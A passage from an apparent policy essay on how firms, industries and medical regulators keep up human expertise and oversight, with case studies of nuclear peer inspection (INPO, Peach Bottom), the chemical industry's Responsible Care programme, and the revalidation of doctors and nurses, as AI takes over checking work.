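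A firm might prefer to keep no reserve and hire experts when it needs them. Singh and colleagues find that two identical firms can diverge, with one building its workers' skill and the other relying on the shared labour pool. Relying on the pool could work as long as firms need help at different times. If many of them used the same checker and it failed everywhere at once, they would all be looking for the same few experts. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues for a publicly funded reserve of experts who stay in practice on simulators, which would spread the cost more widely.

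Employers also neglect skill when other people suffer from their mistakes. With the intermediate checker, an organization that bears only 30 percent of the harm keeps a skill level of 0.57 instead of 2.46, and catches 23 percent of errors when the checker first fails instead of 50 percent. Being able to catch half would add the following amounts to its own cost per period:

| Checker | Organization bears all the harm | Organization bears 30% of the harm |
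|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0 | 0.030 |
| Intermediate | 0 | 0.117 |
| Strong | 0.106 | 0.190 |

An organization that bears little of the harm has more to gain by evading a minimum requirement for unaided skill. Making it pay for the damage would reduce that incentive, but with a strong checker, even full liability would leave its reserve of skill below the standard.

Liability insurance could weaken the incentive further, since the insurer pays part of the damages. *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) models a professional firm that promises to compensate clients if it misses an AI system's mistakes. A firm with skilled staff expects to pay less often, so it can afford to promise more, and clients can take a larger promise as a sign of competence. If the insurer charges all firms the same rate without inspecting them, skilled firms subsidize unskilled ones and gain less from staying skilled.

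An insurer that audits training logs, emergency drills and staffing can charge skilled firms less, which restores part of the reward for keeping people in practice. Bauer's result is theoretical and depends on insurers being willing to pay for audits when clients receive much of the benefit.

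## Mutual inspection in nuclear power and the chemical industry

American nuclear utilities already have something like the insurer in Bauer's model, which audits firms and charges the skilled ones less. The utilities inspect each other's plants, and their collective insurer reads the reports. The chemical industry tried a less strict form of self-regulation, in which firms adopted a common code and assessed themselves. Both industries acted after disasters that damaged the reputation of every firm, including those with good safety records.

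### Why nuclear utilities founded their own inspectorate

In March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident told the industry to set and police its own standards, as well as obeying strict government ones. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, two months after the commission's report.

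Nuclear utilities had good reason to worry about each other's safety, because another accident at any plant might have turned the public against nuclear power. A careful utility could lose its business through a careless one's mistake. In *Hostages of Each Other*, the political scientist Joseph Rees (1994) describes how the industry then transformed its safety standards, and he considers the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) a surprising success for self-regulation.

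INPO describes itself in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). It is a nonprofit company with 22 members, including every US utility that runs a nuclear plant. Members' chief executives sit on its board, and a council of 10 to 15 people from outside the industry advises them. The NRC checks whether plants comply with federal rules, while INPO judges them against "standards of excellence" that the utilities help write and that often go further than the rules.

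### Inspections, grades and insurance

After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a national commission studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of the commission's report, describes INPO's inspection teams, which usually had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for a single inspection.

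INPO inspected each site every two years. An inspection team studied data from the plant for two weeks, spent two weeks there, and took another week or two to review its findings. It looked at maintenance, engineering and the way staff dealt with past mistakes, and it assessed operators in a simulator. INPO discouraged checklists because it did not want plants to aim only to complete a list.

Inspectors averaged four or five inspections a year, so an engineer on loan for 18 months would see six or seven plants and could take what they learned back to their employer. The arrangement therefore adds to the industry's oversight capacity as well as using it. Members contribute labour, as the Philippine irrigators do.

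INPO graded each plant from 1, the best, to 5. About 40 percent of sites had a 1, between 40 and 50 percent had a 2, and most of the others had a 3 or 4. At a yearly conference, INPO's president took the chief executives into a private room and showed them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot.

Poor results can also cost members money through their insurance rates, because members have told INPO to send its evaluation reports to their collective insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL).

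INPO also accredits the training programmes at each plant. A separate board can put a programme on probation or withdraw its accreditation. A former NRC official told Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that the NRC had in effect delegated some of its authority over training to INPO. INPO recently added an industry-wide standard on proficiency because weaknesses in proficiency were affecting safety and reliability. Like the German chambers' examinations, accreditation regulates the quality of training but doesn't require anyone to train more people.

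If a member does not respond to criticism, INPO's chief executive raises the matter with the member's chief executive and then, if necessary, with its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership. These steps resemble the graduated sanctions in Ostrom's cases, although they escalate mostly by involving more powerful people rather than by increasing fines.

### Three years of warnings at Peach Bottom

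INPO's dealings with a member rarely become public. One exception concerns Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent the company's directors a 12-page letter recounting three years of warnings. The company's president, John Austin (1988), forwarded it to the NRC.

The warnings began after an inspection in December 1984 found that performance was declining. INPO privately told the company's two top executives that managers and supervisors were unwilling to confront or correct their staff. Several of the problems had appeared in earlier inspection reports.

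INPO brought its next inspection forward to December 1985. Pate then wrote to the chief executive, James Everett, that standards at the plant were "unacceptably low", and INPO gave the plant a 5. Management was so defensive at the closing meeting that INPO sent Everett a special letter. In April 1986 a small INPO team returned to check progress, and Pate met Everett and Austin privately about a recent mistake with the reactor's control rods.

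The NRC was losing patience too. In June 1986 it fined the company $200,000 for errors by licensed operators, and in November its chairman met Everett. INPO had inspected the plant again in October, found some improvement and raised the grade to 4.

Late in 1986 the company hired six engineers from General Electric to work alongside the operators and encourage more professional behaviour. The engineers reported what they saw to the company's managers, who did not fix it, and then to the NRC. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) explains that the regulator no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would run the plant safely.

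The company interviewed its staff and contractors, but let INPO see the records only after Pate insisted. Interviewees described operators playing video games and fighting with rubber bands and paper balls in the control room. On one occasion, according to an interview, everyone in the room was asleep.

Pate first briefed a committee of the board in August 1987, five months after the shutdown. He told the directors that the company's approach to managing its reactors had not changed and that any improvements were unlikely to last. In September INPO gave the plant another rating of 5. That month managers told the NRC that the problems were mainly confined to the plant, although INPO and a panel from other utilities had told them that headquarters was responsible.

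In his letter of 11 January 1988, Pate pointed out that operators and plant managers had lost their posts, while apparently nobody at headquarters had been held accountable. He asked the company to give copies of the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners, the NRC and every director.

Austin left within weeks. Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group, reports that he resigned on 3 February after INPO's criticism became public. The company called it a retirement in a press release of 7 March, which his successor, Joseph Paquette (1988), sent to the NRC. The same release announced that Everett would retire in April and that a former head of the Navy's nuclear power school would take charge of the reactors. The plant stayed closed until 1989, when the NRC voted to let it restart, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

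### How much depended on the regulator

INPO identified weak supervision at Peach Bottom more than two years before the shutdown, but neither its private criticism nor NEIL's right to the inspection reports, in place since November 1984, corrected the problem. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown. Yet Peach Bottom ran for more than a year after its first 5, until the NRC closed it.

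When Pate wrote to the board, the company already needed the NRC's approval to restart its reactors. His letter probably helped remove the executives, since he blamed them by position and sent it to people who could replace them. But nobody can say whether the board would have acted on the same letter while the plant was still making money. The NRC's *Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance* (1988) concluded that the company responded fully only after a good deal of pressure from the NRC and other outside organizations.

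The inspections also missed the worst behaviour, operators sleeping on shift, which was unlikely to happen in front of a visiting team. Engineers who worked the same shifts reported it. Pate thought that the operators' resentment of these outsiders had probably made them behave worse. He warned the company against adding layers of independent reviewers, because managers would feel less responsible for their own staff. He may have been right about the managers, but without the engineers the NRC might have learned about the sleeping much later.

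Lack of skill was not the main problem either, since the operators held licences. Oversight capacity also depends on attention, and a test can show that an operator knows how to respond to an alarm without showing that he will be awake when one sounds.

A regulator can also rely too heavily on the industry's inspectors. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, a 1996 report by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, quoted an NRC official who had complained in 1987 that the agency "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". In April 2026 the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". He has cited the industry's strong safety culture in defending plans to reduce the NRC's own inspections. With fewer inspections of its own, the NRC could still close a plant, but it would depend more on INPO to find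 out when it should.

INPO's membership may also become less complete. In April 2026, only one of the nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Some of the others said they might join, and an adviser to one thought it was too early to commit. If a company outside INPO had an accident, the members would probably suffer from the public reaction too.

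### Good results and hidden grades

INPO reports that the typical US plant is now available to produce more than 93 percent of its potential output, and that workers' radiation doses and industrial accidents are near record lows. But emergency reactor shutdowns, known as scrams, increased in late 2023 and early 2024 after two record-low years, and INPO says the industry is struggling to halve the number of serious events from the 2021 level.

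The long-term improvement is real, but it is hard to tell how much of it is due to INPO. Every US operator joined, so there are no comparable plants outside the system. The NRC also changed its oversight after Three Mile Island, and utilities had decades to learn from experience. Camacho cites 1998 modelling from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which INPO led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output, but that result depends on assumptions about what would have happened without INPO.

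Utilities also gain directly from running their plants well. An INPO executive put the cost of recovering from even a simple scram at about $10 million. A company might therefore follow good advice from its peers without any threat of punishment.

INPO keeps its reports confidential because it believes staff would otherwise be less frank with inspectors. As a result, people living near a plant cannot learn its grade, and outsiders cannot check whether INPO is too lenient with the companies that govern it. INPO makes sure the NRC hears of any breach of federal rules it discovers, but a plant can be badly managed without an obvious breach. At Peach Bottom, the executives left only after the criticism had reached a wider audience.

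In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, discovered that acid from a coolant leak had eaten a hole the size of a football into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin inner lining still held back the pressurized water. Just before the discovery, the NRC had given the plant the best rating on all 17 performance indicators.

The corrosion had gone on for years, and neither INPO's inspections nor the NRC's had prevented it. Two sets of inspectors offer less protection than they seem to if both trust the same reassuring information. Critics could see how wrong the NRC's ratings had been because they were public, but INPO does not publish its grades, so its judgement is much harder to examine.

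### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies launched a code of conduct called Responsible Care the following year, and the main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in 1989. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Nash compared the environmental codes of several US trade associations and found that such codes emerged in industries the public distrusted or considered unsafe.

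Chemical companies had an economic interest similar to that of the nuclear utilities. Most people did not distinguish between one chemical company and another, so the worst company's mistakes hurt them all. But the rules were much weaker, as *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) explains. Members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices, in areas such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. Each company chose its own targets, so it could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by phasing out a toxic solvent or by using less paper in its offices.

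Companies assessed their own progress once a year and the chief executive signed the result, but nobody from outside had to verify it. The association could expel members that persistently ignored the code but had never done so, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law also limits how far rival firms may punish each other.

### Whether members polluted less

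King and Lenox tested Responsible Care with government records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of the firms took part in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were mostly large and owned about a third of the facilities.

King and Lenox weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity, because some chemicals are far more dangerous than others. They based the weights on the smallest spill of each chemical that companies must report to the authorities, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit in a given year, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate. They counted a firm as improving if its average score fell from one year to the next.

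Members of Responsible Care started out polluting more than comparable non-members and improved more slowly. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with its own record, to allow for lasting differences between firms, the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant. But this comparison relied on only the few firms that joined or left during the period. The results provide no evidence that Responsible Care made its members improve faster, and they are too uncertain to show that it slowed them down.

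The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, but after 1990 the improvement sped up only among non-members. The industry-wide decline is therefore weak evidence that the association succeeded. INPO's figures for the whole nuclear industry have the same weakness, and there are no non-members to compare.

There are other possible explanations. Members may have reported their emissions more honestly, which would make them look dirtier. Responsible Care may also have drawn attention to companies that had not joined, and so put more pressure on them. The codes also covered things that emissions do not measure, such as readiness for accidents. But later estimates for the years before outside certification were even less favourable, suggesting that membership raised a plant's pollution relative to its output by about 15 percent.

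### Adding outside certification

By 2002 the association had replaced the old codes with a new management system. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), its representative responded to King and Lenox's criticism by citing this change and a compulsory security programme with outside verification. From 2005, members needed third-party certification of their Responsible Care systems. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that gave his research with Lenox some of the credit for improving the programme.

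The change allowed researchers to compare members before and after certification, with non-members as a control group. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) used data from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically discernible average effect on emissions.

In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) studied the probability and severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. Again the average effect was not significant. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

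Certification may have changed little because a certifier can confirm that a company has the required procedures even if its emissions stay high. Certification also doesn't specify what happens to a company that performs badly. By contrast, in the irrigation systems Ostrom studied, guards checked whether farmers took water out of turn, and farmers who did could be fined.

### What the contrast supports

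| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 22 today | 160 firms in King and Lenox's sample in 1996 |
| Who checks | Permanent inspectors and staff from other members | Each company checks itself |
| What they check | How people run the plant | Progress in adopting management practices |
| Who learns the result | All the chief executives, and the insurer | The trade association |
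| Consequences | Criticism from peers, higher insurance costs, pressure on the board, suspension | Offers of help; expulsion possible but unused |
| Role of a regulator | Can close a plant | Does not enforce the code |

The comparison fits Ostrom's findings on monitoring and sanctions. It also suggests that monitors need to examine performance itself. King and Lenox concluded that "informed outsiders" may have to administer penalties, since members have reasons to go easy on each other or to use sanctions against their rivals. They credit Rees with describing the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

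The two industries differ in too many other ways for us to conclude that inspection and penalties caused their different results. King and Lenox mention that fewer companies run nuclear plants than make chemicals, and that regulation shielded the nuclear companies from competition. A utility that could recover the cost of inspections from its customers had less reason to resist inspection than a chemical company that might lose sales. Reactors are also fairly similar, so an operator from one plant can judge another, whereas chemical companies make thousands of products and guard their methods.

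The harm also falls on different people. A badly run reactor shuts down often and costs its owner money, while much of the damage from chemical emissions falls on the neighbours. Success has also been measured differently, since nobody has compared INPO members with non-members the way King and Lenox did for Responsible Care. A better test would compare firms in one industry with and without penalties. The certification studies come closest, but they examined a change in who did the checking, not in the penalty for failing.

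King and Lenox also point out that the chemical companies were protecting a shared reputation. A trade association can protect its members for years by improving their public image, whatever their factories emit, whereas fishers who catch too many fish will run out even if they persuade everybody that the fishery is healthy. A professional body that certifies expertise faces a similar temptation to the trade association, because clients who cannot judge the work themselves may not notice a decline in its members' skill for a long time.

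## Renewing the licences of doctors and nurses

A doctor or nurse who qualified 20 years ago may no longer be competent, and the bodies that license or certify them have to check. In Britain, the General Medical Council (GMC) regulates doctors, and the Nursing and Midwifery Council (NMC) regulates nurses and midwives. In Australia, national boards cover 16 health professions. American states license doctors, while private specialty boards issue certificates that many hospitals and insurers expect doctors to hold.

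### How British doctors keep their licences

Since December 2012, British doctors have had to renew their licences, normally every five years, through a process called revalidation. It works as follows:

1. The doctor collects six types of evidence, which the GMC's *Guidance on supporting information for revalidation* lists as continuing education, work to improve quality, significant events, feedback from patients, feedback from colleagues, and compliments and complaints.
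2. Once a year the doctor discusses this evidence with a trained appraiser, usually another doctor. The appraisal has to cover all of the doctor's medical work.
3. A senior doctor called the responsible officer, often the medical director of the hospital, reviews the appraisals along with any investigations, disciplinary cases or retraining.
4. The responsible officer recommends that the GMC renew the licence or defer the decision, or reports that the doctor is not taking part.
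5. The GMC decides. A doctor who loses the licence can stay on the register but cannot treat NHS patients or prescribe.

Revalidation requires no examination or minimum number of hours. Doctors also have some freedom in how they gather evidence. In 2020 the GMC stopped requiring a structured questionnaire for feedback, according to NHS Education for Scotland's *GMC guidance on Supporting Info for revalidation* (2020).

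Doubts about a doctor's competence mostly go through channels other than revalidation. An employer can arrange retraining or agree limits on what the doctor does. In more serious cases the GMC can issue a warning or accept formal promises from the doctor, and a tribunal can impose conditions, suspend the doctor or strike them off. Doctors under such restrictions must still revalidate, and the GMC tells responsible officers that they should normally be able to recommend revalidation for those who comply.

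### Bristol, Shipman and the end of self-rule

For most of its history the GMC was a body of doctors who judged other doctors, until two scandals changed this. In the late 1990s it had 104 members, about three quarters of them doctors, and the profession elected more than half of the council.

The first concerned heart surgery on children at the Bristol Royal Infirmary. *Learning from Bristol*, the report of a public inquiry chaired by Ian Kennedy (2001), estimated that between 1991 and 1995, 30 to 35 more babies died there after open-heart surgery than would have died at a typical hospital. Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist who eventually moved to Australia, had raised concerns in 1990 and later collected figures on the deaths, but the operations continued until 1995.

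Kennedy described a "club culture" in which a few senior people held too much power and others found it hard to speak up. He thought most of the staff were dedicated, but nobody had clear responsibility for monitoring the results of surgery.

The second scandal was the case of Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester who murdered about 250 patients. This time another doctor did report her concerns. In March 1998 Linda Reynolds, from a neighbouring practice, told the coroner that too many of Shipman's patients were dying. The police investigated badly and closed the case, and Shipman killed three more people before his arrest.

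Dame Janet Smith, who led the Shipman inquiry, found that doctors were generally reluctant to report one another. In *Safeguarding Patients* (2004), she called for better protection for people who raised concerns. She also criticized the General Medical Council for putting doctors' interests ahead of patients' safety, and noted that many doctors thought the council existed to represent them.

The GMC had planned to start revalidation in April 2005. Smith objected that the plan relied on appraisals that did not really evaluate whether a doctor was fit to practise. The government postponed revalidation, and responsible officers were among the later additions to the plan. Even the final version might not have stopped Shipman, whose patients liked him and who could probably have collected good feedback.

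After the Bristol inquiry, Parliament created a body, now called the Professional Standards Authority, to oversee the health regulators. Since 2009 the GMC's council has had equal numbers of doctors and lay members, and doctors no longer elect any of its members. The Privy Council, which acts on the advice of ministers, can direct the GMC if it fails to do its job.

These events suggest a limit to one of Ostrom's best-supported principles, that monitors should answer to the users. Irrigators who tolerate theft lose water themselves, but surgeons who tolerate a bad colleague lose very little because the patients bear the harm. Monitors who answer only to surgeons therefore have weak reasons to be strict. Lay members and outside supervisors give patients some influence.

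The balance is still in dispute. In March 2026 the Department of Health and Social Care's *Reforming the General Medical Council legislative framework* (2026) proposed replacing most of the 1983 Medical Act. The GMC would make its own rules for "periodic assessment", the new legal term for revalidation, and would remain answerable to the Professional Standards Authority, the Privy Council and Parliament. The GMC (2026) expected the government to put a revised version before the legislatures in the autumn. The British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, wants doctors "at the heart of decision-making". It also announced legal action against the government over the GMC's right to appeal against tribunal decisions in *Reform the GMC to protect patients and doctors* (2026).

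### How often doctors report colleagues

Colleagues often know about a doctor's failings before any regulator does. But a doctor who reports a colleague may lose a friend or a source of referrals, while the benefit goes to future patients.

*Professionalism in Medicine* (Campbell, Regan and colleagues, 2007) reports a survey of 1,662 physicians in the United States. Ninety-six percent agreed that doctors should report impaired or incompetent colleagues, but 45 percent of those who had encountered such a colleague admitted that they had not always done so.

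DesRoches, Rao and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2010) asked 1,891 American physicians similar questions. About 17 percent had direct personal knowledge of an incompetent or impaired colleague in the past three years, and two thirds of those had reported the person. The most common reasons for not reporting were believing that someone else was dealing with the problem (19 percent), believing that nothing would happen (15 percent) and fearing retribution (12 percent).

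These figures rely on doctors' own accounts, so the true reporting rate may be lower, though some who said nothing may have been right that somebody else was handling the problem. Either way, a system that depends on colleagues to come forward will miss a substantial share of cases. A gradual loss of skill may be even harder to report than drunkenness or a run of deaths, since there may be no single event to describe.

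### Whether revalidation has worked

The GMC commissioned a national evaluation from a group of universities. *Evaluating the Regulatory Impact of Medical Revalidation*, by Archer and colleagues (2018), combined surveys, interviews, recordings of appraisals and GMC records. More than 26,000 doctors answered the main survey, about one in six of those invited.

Annual appraisal had become far more regular, which was an achievement because many doctors had previously gone years without one. Only about four in ten of the doctors surveyed had changed something about their practice, behaviour or learning as a result of their latest appraisal, and the survey's low response rate makes this figure uncertain.

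The evaluation could not show whether revalidation made patients safer, because Britain introduced it for every doctor within a few years, leaving no similar group for comparison. Doctors' own accounts of changing their practice are also a poor substitute for measurements of their work. In *Does regulation increase the rate at which doctors leave practice?*, Gutacker, Bloor and colleagues (2019) linked revalidation to more departures among English hospital consultants. These departures helped patients if the consultants who left were the least competent, but they shrank the pool of experts for little benefit if those consultants were merely close to retirement and tired of paperwork.

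### The American boards and the revolt against them

American specialists once held their certificates for life. In 1990 the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), the largest specialty board, began issuing certificates that expired after ten years. Doctors it had already certified kept their lifetime certificates.

The 24 boards of the American Board of Medical Specialties (ABMS) have followed common rules since January 2024. The ABMS's *Standards for Continuing Certification* (2021) requires each board to assess whether a doctor still has the knowledge, judgment and skills to practise safely, and to decide at least every five years whether the doctor keeps the certificate. The board must first warn doctors at risk of losing it and give them a chance to catch up. If they don't catch up, the board changes their status on a public website, but they can regain the certificate later. They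 keep their state licence but may lose hospital privileges or insurance contracts.

The boards reached this arrangement after doctors revolted. In January 2014 ABIM began requiring doctors to complete some activity every two years, and announced whether each one was keeping up. Paul Teirstein, a cardiologist in California, started a petition against the changes and gathered more than 19,000 signatures. He and others then founded a rival board that recertified doctors without an examination.

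Doctors complained about fees, lost time and irrelevant questions. *A Cost Analysis of the American Board of Internal Medicine's Maintenance-of-Certification Program* (Sandhu, Dudley and Kazi, 2015) estimated that the program would cost the average internist $23,607 over ten years. About 90 percent of that was the value of the doctor's time.

In February 2015 Richard Baron, president of the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), apologized and wrote that the board "clearly got it wrong". ABIM suspended its requirement that doctors assess their own practice. It later offered shorter tests, and in 2022 it introduced a few questions every quarter as an alternative to the ten-year examination. Some states, starting with Oklahoma in 2016, passed laws restricting the use of recertification as a condition of a licence or, in some cases, a job.

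The ABMS standards of 2021 also reflected the pressure. According to ACEHP Almanac's *The American Board of Medical Specialties Announces New Standards for Continuing Certification*, ABIM thought comments from internists had done most to shape the section on improving health care. An ABMS (2025) summary of the boards' requirements shows that activities to improve care had become optional for internists by June 2025. A second petition, in 2023, attracted more than 20,000 signatures, but this time ABIM kept its programme.

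Ostrom would expect rules to work better when the people they affect can help change them, and the revolt did remove some badly designed requirements. But it also removed the part of ABIM's programme that covered how doctors treated their own patients. The part that remained compulsory was mainly a test of knowledge.

### Recertification and the quality of care

The lifetime certificates created a natural experiment. Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2014), in *JAMA*, compared 956 internists who certified in 1991 and had to recertify with 974 who certified in 1989 and did not. They measured hospital admissions that good outpatient care might have prevented, among tens of thousands of older patients, before and after the first group's deadline. The requirement made no significant difference to these admissions. Medical costs grew by $167 less per patient in the group that had to recertify,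 about 2.5 percent of the average cost. The lower spending could mean that patients had fewer unnecessary tests or that they went without something useful.

In the same issue, Hayes, Jackson and colleagues (2014) compared 71 internists with expiring certificates and 34 with lifetime ones at four hospitals for military veterans. They found no significant differences on ten measures of care, such as control of blood pressure. The veterans' health system already monitored these measures closely, so recertification may have had little left to improve.

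Later results were somewhat more favourable. Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2018) followed 1,260 internists who had all certified in 1991. Among diabetic patients whose doctors had kept their certificates, 58 percent had their blood sugar tested at least twice a year, compared with 54 percent of those whose doctors had not. More conscientious doctors may simply be more likely to recertify. ABIM employed several of the researchers on both of Gray's studies, and the ABMS published a review of such research (2024). Both organizations have a stake in the answer.

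Doctors' examination scores do seem to predict how their patients fare. In a 2021 study of 1,410 internists, Gray and colleagues looked at patients whose symptoms doctors often misdiagnose. Those who saw doctors in the top third on diagnostic questions had 2.9 fewer deaths per 1,000 visits over the next 90 days than those who saw doctors in the bottom third. This supports using tests to identify weak doctors, but it does not show that taking the tests makes doctors better.

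### Counting hours of practice

Nurses in Britain renew their registration every three years. They need 450 hours of practice, 35 hours of continuing education, five pieces of feedback and five written reflections, according to the NMC's *What is revalidation*. They discuss the reflections with another nurse or midwife. A confirmer then checks that the nurse has met these requirements, but does not judge whether the nurse is competent. *Practice Nurse* advises that the confirmer should ideally be the nurse's line manager.

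Nurses who do not meet the renewal requirements lose their registration and must apply to rejoin the register. If someone complains about a nurse's work, a panel can issue a caution, impose conditions, suspend the nurse or strike them off.

In Australia, practitioners declare each year whether they have practised enough, and their board may audit them. The minimum varies by profession, according to *Review of registration standards* (2026), a consultation paper from the Australian Health Practitioner Regulation Agency (Ahpra) and the national boards. The Medical Board of Australia's *FAQ* gives the figures for doctors, and *Board proposes new test for doctors returning to practice* (O'Rourke, 2026) compares them with British Columbia's.

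| Who | Minimum practice | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists, Australia | 250 hours in 5 years | 50 hours |
| Nurses, Australia | 450 hours in 5 years | 90 hours |
| Nurses, Britain | 450 hours in 3 years | 150 hours |
| Doctors, Australia | 152 hours in 1 year or 456 in 3 | 152 hours |
| Reactor operators, United States | 56 or 60 hours per quarter | 224 to 240 hours |
| Doctors, British Columbia | 960 hours in 3 years | 320 hours |

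Australian dentists need only have practised at some point in the past five years. The boards propose a common minimum of 450 hours of practice in three years or 150 hours in one year. The ANMF (2026), a union representing more than 356,000 nurses, midwives and care workers, wants to keep the five-year period for nurses.

The definition of practice matters more than the total hours. The Australian definition includes management, teaching, research and policy work, so a surgeon who no longer operates can meet the minimum by teaching. Returning to surgery would count as a change of role and might require retraining, but a doctor can meet the minimum hours without having recently treated anyone. Chiropractors and osteopaths who treat patients face a stricter rule that requires recent clinical practice.

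A practitioner who does not meet the standard can often return to practice. Under Ahpra's draft *Registration standard* (2026), the board would consider how long the person had been away and what work they planned to do. It could require education, supervised practice or an examination. It could also impose conditions or refuse registration.

Regulators have little evidence for any of these numbers. Main and Anderson (2023) reviewed the research for Ahpra in *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, and Ahpra concluded that there was no good evidence on how much practice people need to stay competent. Skills fade faster in people early in their careers than in those with more experience. That is a reason to worry about beginners who let AI do much of their work, although the research was on people who had stopped practising.

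There is also little evidence for compulsory education. *Evidence for continuing professional development standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, another systematic review, found no direct evidence for any particular amount of it. In one American study, doctors under stricter education rules moved from the 50th to the 54th percentile in a recertification examination, but the researchers could not link this to better care.

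Checks on whether people tell the truth are also modest. In July 2026 the NMC (2026) announced plans to double the number of nurses whose evidence it verifies and to choose them entirely at random. It was due to consult on these and other changes until December.

### What licensing costs

Any rule that keeps incompetent people out of a profession can also keep out competent ones, as guild rules often did. In *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market* (2013), the economists Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger estimated that 29 percent of American workers needed a government licence, up from about 5 percent in the early 1950s. Licensed workers earned about 18 percent more than similar workers without a licence.

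Part of that gap may reflect ability that the researchers could not observe. In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, Kleiner and Evan Soltas (2023) compared states that license an occupation with states that do not. They found that licensing raised wages by about 15 percent and reduced employment by about 29 percent.

American states differ in whether nurse practitioners, who have advanced training, may prescribe drugs without a doctor's supervision. In *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements*, Kleiner, Marier and colleagues (2016) found that stricter rules raised the price of a routine child check-up by 3 to 16 percent. They found no effect on infant deaths or the cost of malpractice insurance.

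Defenders of licensing reply that patients cannot judge the quality of care. George Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed that if buyers cannot tell good sellers from bad, they pay only for average quality, and the good sellers leave. Hayne Leland applied this to the professions in 1979 and found that a minimum standard could make everyone better off. But he warned that a profession setting its own standard might set it too high, since scarcity raises its members' incomes.

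There is also evidence for hidden quality. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) found that licensing midwives reduced deaths among mothers by roughly 7 percent, based on laws that American states and cities introduced between 1900 and 1940. Kleiner and Soltas found that customers valued licensed services more, which offset about 80 percent of the increase in prices. They still estimated an overall loss equal to 12 percent of the value that workers and customers gained from an occupation.

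The case for licensing is weaker in home repairs, where customers can read reviews. Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024), in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, found that stricter licensing was associated with higher prices but not with more satisfied customers. Licensing is probably easier to justify in medicine, because reviews are a less reliable guide to the quality of a diagnosis than to the quality of work on a kitchen.

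Nearly all of this research is about entry requirements. Renewal rules instead burden people who already have a licence and would otherwise benefit from keeping others out. They could also push experienced people to retire early. A body that wanted to preserve an expert pool might therefore do better to test established members more and make entry no harder than necessary, although established members usually have more influence over the rules than applicants do.

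### No test without AI

By late 2026, none of these bodies required doctors or nurses to prove that they could do their work without AI. In Britain and Australia, an hour spent approving an AI system's suggestions counts as practice, just as an hour of unaided work does. Neither the GMC's six types of evidence nor the ABMS standards distinguish between the two.

American doctors who choose a supervised examination may have to answer without a chatbot, but only as a by-product of examination security. ABIM's quarterly questions are open-book, and doctors answer them on their own computers, so a good score may increasingly reflect how well a doctor uses reference tools. That skill is useful, but hospitals also need doctors who can work without those tools when they fail.

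British nursing regulation has focused on using AI well. *NMC seeking insight on nurses' use of AI* (Harland, 2026) reported in June that the Nursing and Midwifery Council (NMC) was asking nurses about their experience of the technology. The NMC (2026) then proposed new guidance on technology and stronger wording in its code on using AI safely and effectively.

The regulators might not need new laws to go further. Britain's draft order would let the GMC add criteria to its periodic assessment through its own rules, and the American boards already have a duty to assess skills. The regulators would first have to decide which tasks a doctor should still be able to do alone, and a family doctor, a surgeon and a radiologist would need different tests.

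## Colonoscopy and breast screening after the arrival of AI

Deciding what a doctor should be able to do alone is easier when the task is already measured. Clinics record how often doctors find growths during a colonoscopy, and breast screening programmes set a minimum number of mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) that each reader must examine. AI now does part of the work in both fields, which affects what these measures can show about a doctor's own skill.

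### Detection rates at four Polish clinics

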